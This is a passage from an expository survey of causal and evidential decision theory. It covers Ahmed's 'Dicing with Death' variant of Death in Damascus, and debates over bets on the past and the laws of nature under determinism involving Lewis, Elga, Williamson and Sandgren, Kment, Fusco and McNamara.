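"Dicing with Death" (Ahmed 2014) adds a third option to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the man can let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't foresee how the coin will land. This cuts his chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2, and Ahmed thinks he should obviously pay. But if the man is evenly undecided between the cities, causal decision theory already gives each one an even chance of being safe, so under the theory he shouldn't pay.

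Schwarz replies in a post of his own, also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that a causal agent can't settle on either city, and so ends up undecided until something breaks the tie. The result depends on whether Death can foresee that too. With survival worth 10, death worth 0 and a fee of *d*, the average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal agent, undecided between the cities | Evidential agent |
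|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the first two cases. Only the third supports Ahmed, and it is the one he has in mind.

Schwarz argues that even there, causal decision theory doesn't recommend being undecided. If Death foresees how the tie will break, an undecided man is certain to meet him, so being undecided is worth 0. The man expects going straight to either city to be worth 5. Indecision is rational only if no definite option is better, and here every option is better. Deciding to toss the coin isn't stable either, because a man who is sure he will toss it would have the same chance of survival if he walked to Aleppo instead, and he would keep the fee. The problem therefore has no equilibrium. Arntzenius's proof doesn't rule this out, because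 it assumes a rule that raises the probability of the acts that are better than the present state, and no rule can raise the probability of every option at once.

Schwarz considers two responses: saying that decision theory gives no verdict here, or adding a rule that ranks the unstable states. The measure he suggests ranks deciding to toss the coin highest, as Ahmed wanted, but he still doubts that this decision is obviously rational. An agent who follows evidential decision theory might toss the coin even if the fee were the loss of both arms. Yet a man about to accept that fee could reflect that Death's whereabouts now depended on the coin, and that he could take the same chance and keep his arms.

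Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends causal decision theory against the case. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that the case shows the theory's dependency hypotheses are too impoverished, and uses this to motivate functional decision theory. Solomon thinks the case shows that aversion to risk can't fully explain unstable choices, and considers the right causalist response to pure instability an open problem.

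Schwarz's standard for indecision also leaves the button case with no equilibrium, if whatever breaks the tie follows people's makeup as closely as the 95 per cent suggests. Being undecided with a probability *q* of pressing is then worth −94.5*q*, which is always less than the 0 that Paul would get by refraining, so the state at 1/22 is no longer an equilibrium. Being sure that he will refrain isn't one either, since pressing then looks worth 4.5. But being sure he will refrain is the best of the unstable states, and a rule that picks the best would have him refrain, as Egan and the evidentialists recommend. A causalist who accepts this has to explain why the agent may count what its indecision reveals about it but must ignore what its act would reveal.

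## Choices fixed by the past and the laws of nature

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settles its state at every other time. If determinism is true and a woman keeps her hand down, any world in which she raises it instead must either have a different past or break one of our laws of nature. An agent that deletes the causal arrows into its choice supposes a different act without specifying whether the past would have been different or a law would have been broken.

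For most decisions this doesn't matter, because the agent doesn't care whether some atoms were arranged differently a thousand years ago or whether a law of nature failed for an instant in somebody's brain. Ahmed devised two bets in which the agent does care, and causal decision theory seems to go wrong in both.

### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis preferred to suppose that the laws of nature are broken, as Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. To work out what would have happened if the woman had raised her hand, we consider worlds that match ours until shortly before she raises it. At that point a small event, which Lewis called a miracle, violates our laws and leads smoothly to the raised hand. Afterwards everything obeys our laws again.

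Lewis's miracle closely resembles deleting the arrows into a choice. But deleting an arrow changes only a diagram, while Lewis describes a whole world. Laws have no exceptions, so the law that the miracle breaks is not a law in that world.

The philosopher Cian Dorr found an odd consequence of Lewis's account, and McNamara repeats it in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. In Dorr's example, Frank has spent his career correctly defending a simple deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, there would have been a miracle, the law would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake.

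### A bet on the past

The first bet comes from Ahmed (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. An agent that is certain of determinism must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which is that the past state of the world determined the agent to take Bet 2. The payoffs in dollars are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

If *p* is the agent's credence in P, a causal agent values Bet 1 at 11*p* − 1 and Bet 2 at 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 is better by 9 whatever *p* is, and the agent can't affect the past, so it takes Bet 1. But if it takes Bet 1, the past determined it to do that, so P is false and it loses $1. If it had taken Bet 2, P would have been true and it would have won $1. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory recommends a certain loss over a certain gain and "therefore stands refuted". Kment agrees with him about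 the bet, and compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one isn't taking that very bet.

The payoffs of 10 and −10 can't occur, just as two identical deterministic programs can't make different choices. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can at least cite the few people who took both boxes and found a million dollars, but nobody has ever taken Bet 1 and won.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz thinks the example gets much of its appeal from a loose description of P. If P is the claim that the past *causes* the agent to take Bet 2, the agent can make it false by taking Bet 1, since nothing causes people to do what they don't do. P is then within the agent's control, and causal decision theory recommends Bet 2. It also recommends Bet 2 if the bookmaker settles the bets by watching which one the agent takes, because the payoff then depends on the act.

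To put P outside the agent's control, one would have to spell it out as a long list of exact states that the universe might have been in 10,000 years ago. Schwarz thinks this strict version looks just like Newcomb's problem. P is in effect a favourable prediction, so the agent may as well take the extra money. He admits that his intuitions about it aren't strong. He is right that an intuition about the loose version needn't carry over to the strict one. But the arithmetic does, since an agent that is certain of the laws and knows what the listed states lead to can still be certain that it will lose $1 by taking Bet 1.

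### A bet on the laws

Schwarz accepts Ahmed's other example, from 2013, as a real challenge. In Williamson and Sandgren's version (*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, 2021), a scientist is about to publish a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She has excellent evidence that it does. She must either endorse or deny L, and she cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her.

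Suppose that her credence in L is 0.99, and that she thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny L whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did. On Lewis's account, her possibilities are as follows:

| | Her credence | Would she be right if she endorsed L? | Would she be right if she denied L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.495 | Yes | Yes |
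| L is true and she denies it | 0.495 | No | No |
| L is false | 0.01 | No | Yes |

In the first row, L and the past determine that she endorses L. If she had denied it, there would have been a miracle, which would have made L false and her denial correct. In the second row, she denies L and is wrong, but if she had endorsed it, a miracle would have made L false and her endorsement wrong too. Endorsing L therefore has a value of 0.495 and denying it 0.505, so she should deny it.

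The difference always equals her credence that L is false, however likely she thinks she is to endorse L. More evidence for L shrinks this difference but never makes endorsing L better. Yet if her credence is well calibrated, 99 out of 100 scientists who deny L on evidence like hers will be wrong.

The mistake seems easy to fix if the scientist uses "L is true" and "L is false" as her dependency hypotheses, since endorsing is then worth 0.99 and denying 0.01. As Williamson and Sandgren point out, everyone agrees that she has no influence over the laws, and the truth of L settles which answer is right. The problem arises because Lewis's counterfactuals make L depend on her answer, although she doesn't cause L to be true or false.

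### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no account of supposition can both avoid the second result and recommend two-boxing when the contents of the box depend on the distant past. The proof covers every theory that values an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging the values of the remaining possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities on that supposition. This includes evidential decision theory, the causal theories of Gibbard and Harper, of Lewis, and of Joyce, and any future theory of the same form.

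Elga considers one agent in two situations. In the first, she endorses L by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. In the second, she doesn't care about L. She cares a lot about H, the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand. She would also slightly prefer to keep her hand down. The second situation is Newcomb's problem, with H as the million dollars and a lowered hand as the extra thousand. If a theory recommends keeping the hand down however much she values H, the argument runs:

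1. Suppose that she raises her hand. L can be true only if H is, so L is at most as probable as H.
2. Suppose that she keeps it down. H and L can't both be true, so H is at most as probable as the falsity of L.
3. H must be at least as probable when she supposes keeping her hand down as when she supposes raising it. Otherwise, if she valued H enough, the theory would tell her to raise it.
4. So the probability that L is true if she raises her hand is no greater than the probability that L is false if she keeps it down.

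So she is at least as likely to be right if she denies L as if she endorses it. Anyone who thinks she should endorse L in the first situation and take the extra benefit in the second must give up one of these verdicts or the method of averaging over possible worlds. Elga, who considers himself a causal decision theorist, doesn't say which to give up. He mentions that Wedgwood's theory gives both verdicts, but notes that it faces a proposed counterexample.

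Deleting arrows also gives both verdicts. Suppose a modeller gives H and L their own variables, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, and makes them independent. Deleting the arrows into the agent's choice then keeps both probabilities the same whatever she does, so she endorses L in the first case and keeps her hand down in the second. But when she supposes raising her hand, the model assigns a probability of 0.495 to L being true and H false, which is impossible if she raises it. Elga shows that an agent who rules out such impossible combinations can't hold her credences in both H and L fixed unless her credence in L is at most one half.

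### Denying that these are decisions

Joyce replied to Ahmed in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. According to the summary in Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023), Joyce argues that if L is true, one of the agent's apparent options is physically impossible, though she doesn't know which, so she isn't really facing a decision. She can therefore ignore the possibility that L is true, however probable it is, and choose as if L were false.

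Deciding only for the case in which L is false is much like following Stern's advice to choose only for one's intervening self, but it is harder to accept here. A scientist who decides this way will deny L, and Schwarz reports that Joyce defends that verdict. She ignores the case in which L is true, to which she gives 99 per cent credence, and the right answer seems to depend on that case.

Others conclude that causal decision theory should give no advice in such cases. Williamson and Sandgren discuss a requirement that a dependency hypothesis must hold whatever the agent does, so that agents can't affect what depends on their actions. The counterfactuals in the bet on the laws fail this requirement, because denying L would bring about a world with different laws, in which different things would depend on the scientist's answer. Schwarz is tempted by a related view, that there is no fact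 about what to do in either of Ahmed's cases because the relevant suppositions are undefined.

Lewis's own theory may give no verdict on these bets. McNamara quotes Brian Hedden's observation that if dependency hypotheses may include everything an act doesn't cause, they will include the whole past and all the laws. Under determinism, each hypothesis then entails a particular act, and the other acts have no defined value. The agent in Newcomb's problem could avoid this difficulty by leaving its makeup out of the hypotheses, but that isn't possible here because the bets are about the past and the laws.

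Giving no advice is better than giving bad advice, but it is still unsatisfying. Physicists do endorse deterministic theories, and it is hard to believe that a physicist with overwhelming evidence for such a theory has no more reason to endorse it than to deny it. According to Williamson and Sandgren, Toby Solomon thinks that deliberation requires an agent to reject the possibility of determinism, at least while deciding. McNamara disagrees, and assumes that an agent certain of determinism can still see itself as free. Fernandes's account of deliberation supports McNamara, since it requires only that the agent's beliefs leave its decision open.

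### Changing the past instead of the laws

Dorr and Jeremy Goodman hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On their view, if the scientist had answered differently, the same laws would have held, and the universe would always have been slightly different in its microscopic details. This gives both verdicts Ahmed wants. The scientist endorses L because it would be true whatever she said. The other agent takes Bet 2 because, if it did, the past would have been one that leads to that choice.

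Dorr argues that it is less absurd for the exact arrangement of ancient atoms to depend on what we do than for the laws to do so, because people spend their lives trying to discover the laws but rarely try to discover exact past states. Williamson and Sandgren reply with the example of a scientist who is trying to discover such a state. She is convinced of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. If she endorses this claim and is right, then on Dorr's and Goodman's account the past would have been different if she had denied it, and her denial could also have been right. The theory again permits her to bet against her own evidence.

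Schwarz instead questions why a causal decision theorist should recommend Bet 2. If the agent takes it, P is true, but not *because* the agent took it, so nothing good happens as a result of the choice. Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory based on counterfactual dependence differs from causal decision theory and is better, though Gallow denies that the two differ. Hedden's theory still doesn't avoid Elga's result, which applies to any theory that averages over possible worlds, whatever counterfactuals it uses.

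### Keeping both the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren prefer to hold both the past and the laws fixed by allowing impossible worlds, an idea they take from Daniel Nolan. In one such world, L and the past together determine that the scientist denies L, but she endorses it anyway. They count worlds with more impossibilities as less similar to ours, so that this contradiction doesn't make everything true. Endorsing L is then right if and only if L is true, so the scientist endorses it.

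Williamson and Sandgren also offer a solution that uses only possible worlds. The scientist presumably wants to know whether L holds in the *actual* world. If the agent had answered differently, L might have been false in the resulting world, but it would still have been true of this one. She should therefore interpret the bet as being about this world. They reply to anyone who insists on the other interpretation that it doesn't describe a coherent decision.

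A causal model can give the same verdict without describing what a world with a different act would be like. The modeller draws no arrow from the scientist's choice to L and makes the payoff depend on both. Williamson and Sandgren suggest this for people who take causal dependence as basic. McNamara includes Gallow's 2022 response to Ahmed's cases among accounts of counterfactuals that use causal models. The cut therefore looks better than Lewis's miracles, since it leaves the laws unchanged.

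However, holding everything fixed brings back the first bet, because P then has a settled truth value whatever the agent does and Bet 1 is better either way. Williamson and Sandgren give an even simpler example. Someone offers you a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you don't, while refusing the offer pays nothing. If *b* is your credence that you will take it, a causal agent that holds *b* fixed values the bet at

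−10*b* + 100(1 − *b*) = 100 − 110*b*.

This is positive whenever *b* is below about 0.91. An agent that rarely gambles would therefore accept, although anyone who accepts is certain to lose $10.

To prevent this, they add a rule they proposed in an earlier paper. Before the agent evaluates an act, it discards any hypothesis on which it knows that the act would break the actual laws, and rescales its other credences. When it considers Bet 1, it discards the possibility that P is true and expects −1. When it considers Bet 2, it discards the possibility that P is false and expects 1, so it takes Bet 2. The scientist discards nothing, because she doesn't know what L determines her to do. But if a friend discovers that L determines her to deny L, she discards the possibility that L is true when she considers endorsing it. Endorsing L is then worth 0 and denying it is worth 0.01.

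These verdicts seem right, but the agent no longer always follows dominance reasoning when its choice has no influence. The rule also depends on what the agent *knows* would break the laws. In the strict version of the first bet, a small doubt about L could stop the agent from discarding anything, and then it would take Bet 1 after all.

### An average of the two theories

Kment avoids this sudden change. He thinks an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts that the agent's decision doesn't affect. This amounts to evidential decision theory if those facts determine what the agent does, and to causal decision theory if they don't. An agent that is unsure uses a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on how likely it thinks each case is. In the first bet, an agent certain of determinism takes Bet 2.

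Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with standard causal decision theory about some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he rejects the unrestricted principle of dominance. With the usual payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value by $979,000 on the evidential calculation, while taking both is better by only $1,000 on the causal calculation. If the predictor is equally reliable whether or not determinism is true, and the weights are close to the agent's own credences, an agent that gives determinism a probability of even 1 per cent will take one box. A two-boxer who isn't sure that physics is indeterministic would find this hard to accept.

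### Different suppositions for different bets

Fusco tries to keep both verdicts using the deliberation that Skyrms and Arntzenius describe. She treats the laws as a very reliable predictor. As the agent becomes more confident that she will raise her hand, she also becomes more confident that the laws and the past predicted it. The prizes can influence which way the agent leans, so she may have different credences in Elga's two situations by the time she acts. Elga's proof shows that no single set of credences supports both verdicts, and Fusco replies that she doesn't need a single set.

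If the agent faces both bets at once, Fusco adds up the payoffs. Suppose the agent gets $1,000 for keeping her hand down and a further prize for being right about L. If the prize is $2,000, she can raise her hand, and if it is $100, she should keep it down. Fusco argues that in both cases the agent ends up certain that she did better than she otherwise would have. When the prize is above $1,000, this is no longer Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer isn't committed to keeping the hand down.

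This solution seems to have a gap. A causal agent keeps its hand down in Elga's second situation because it holds its current credence in H fixed while it considers each act. If it does the same in the bet on the laws, Elga's argument applies to whatever credences it has at that moment. At every stage of deliberation, including the last, denying L is then at least as good as endorsing it. To get the verdict she wants, Fusco apparently needs the agent to hold the past fixed in one bet but not in the other.

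McNamara makes a proposal of this kind, arguing that what we hold fixed when we consider what would have happened depends on the question at issue. When the question is whether L is true, as in Frank's case and the scientist's, we hold the laws fixed. In Newcomb's problem, we hold fixed what is in the box.

The difficulty is that Ahmed's first bet raises two questions. In its strict version, an agent that is certain of L can describe its situation by whether L is true instead of whether P is:

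| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | 10 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

According to McNamara, Ahmed regards this table as just as accurate as the first one. Causal decision theory recommends Bet 2 if the agent uses this table, but Bet 1 if the agent uses the table for P. McNamara adds a way of handling this indeterminacy, and his theory gives the same verdict as Ahmed in both bets.

Elga had thought this approach worth exploring but doubted that anyone could easily say, in general, which facts an agent should hold fixed in which decision. He expected particular trouble from problems that combine a bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem about the past, such as Fusco's combined bet. There, the agent's payoff depends on both the past and the laws, and the agent can't hold both fixed without considering impossible worlds.
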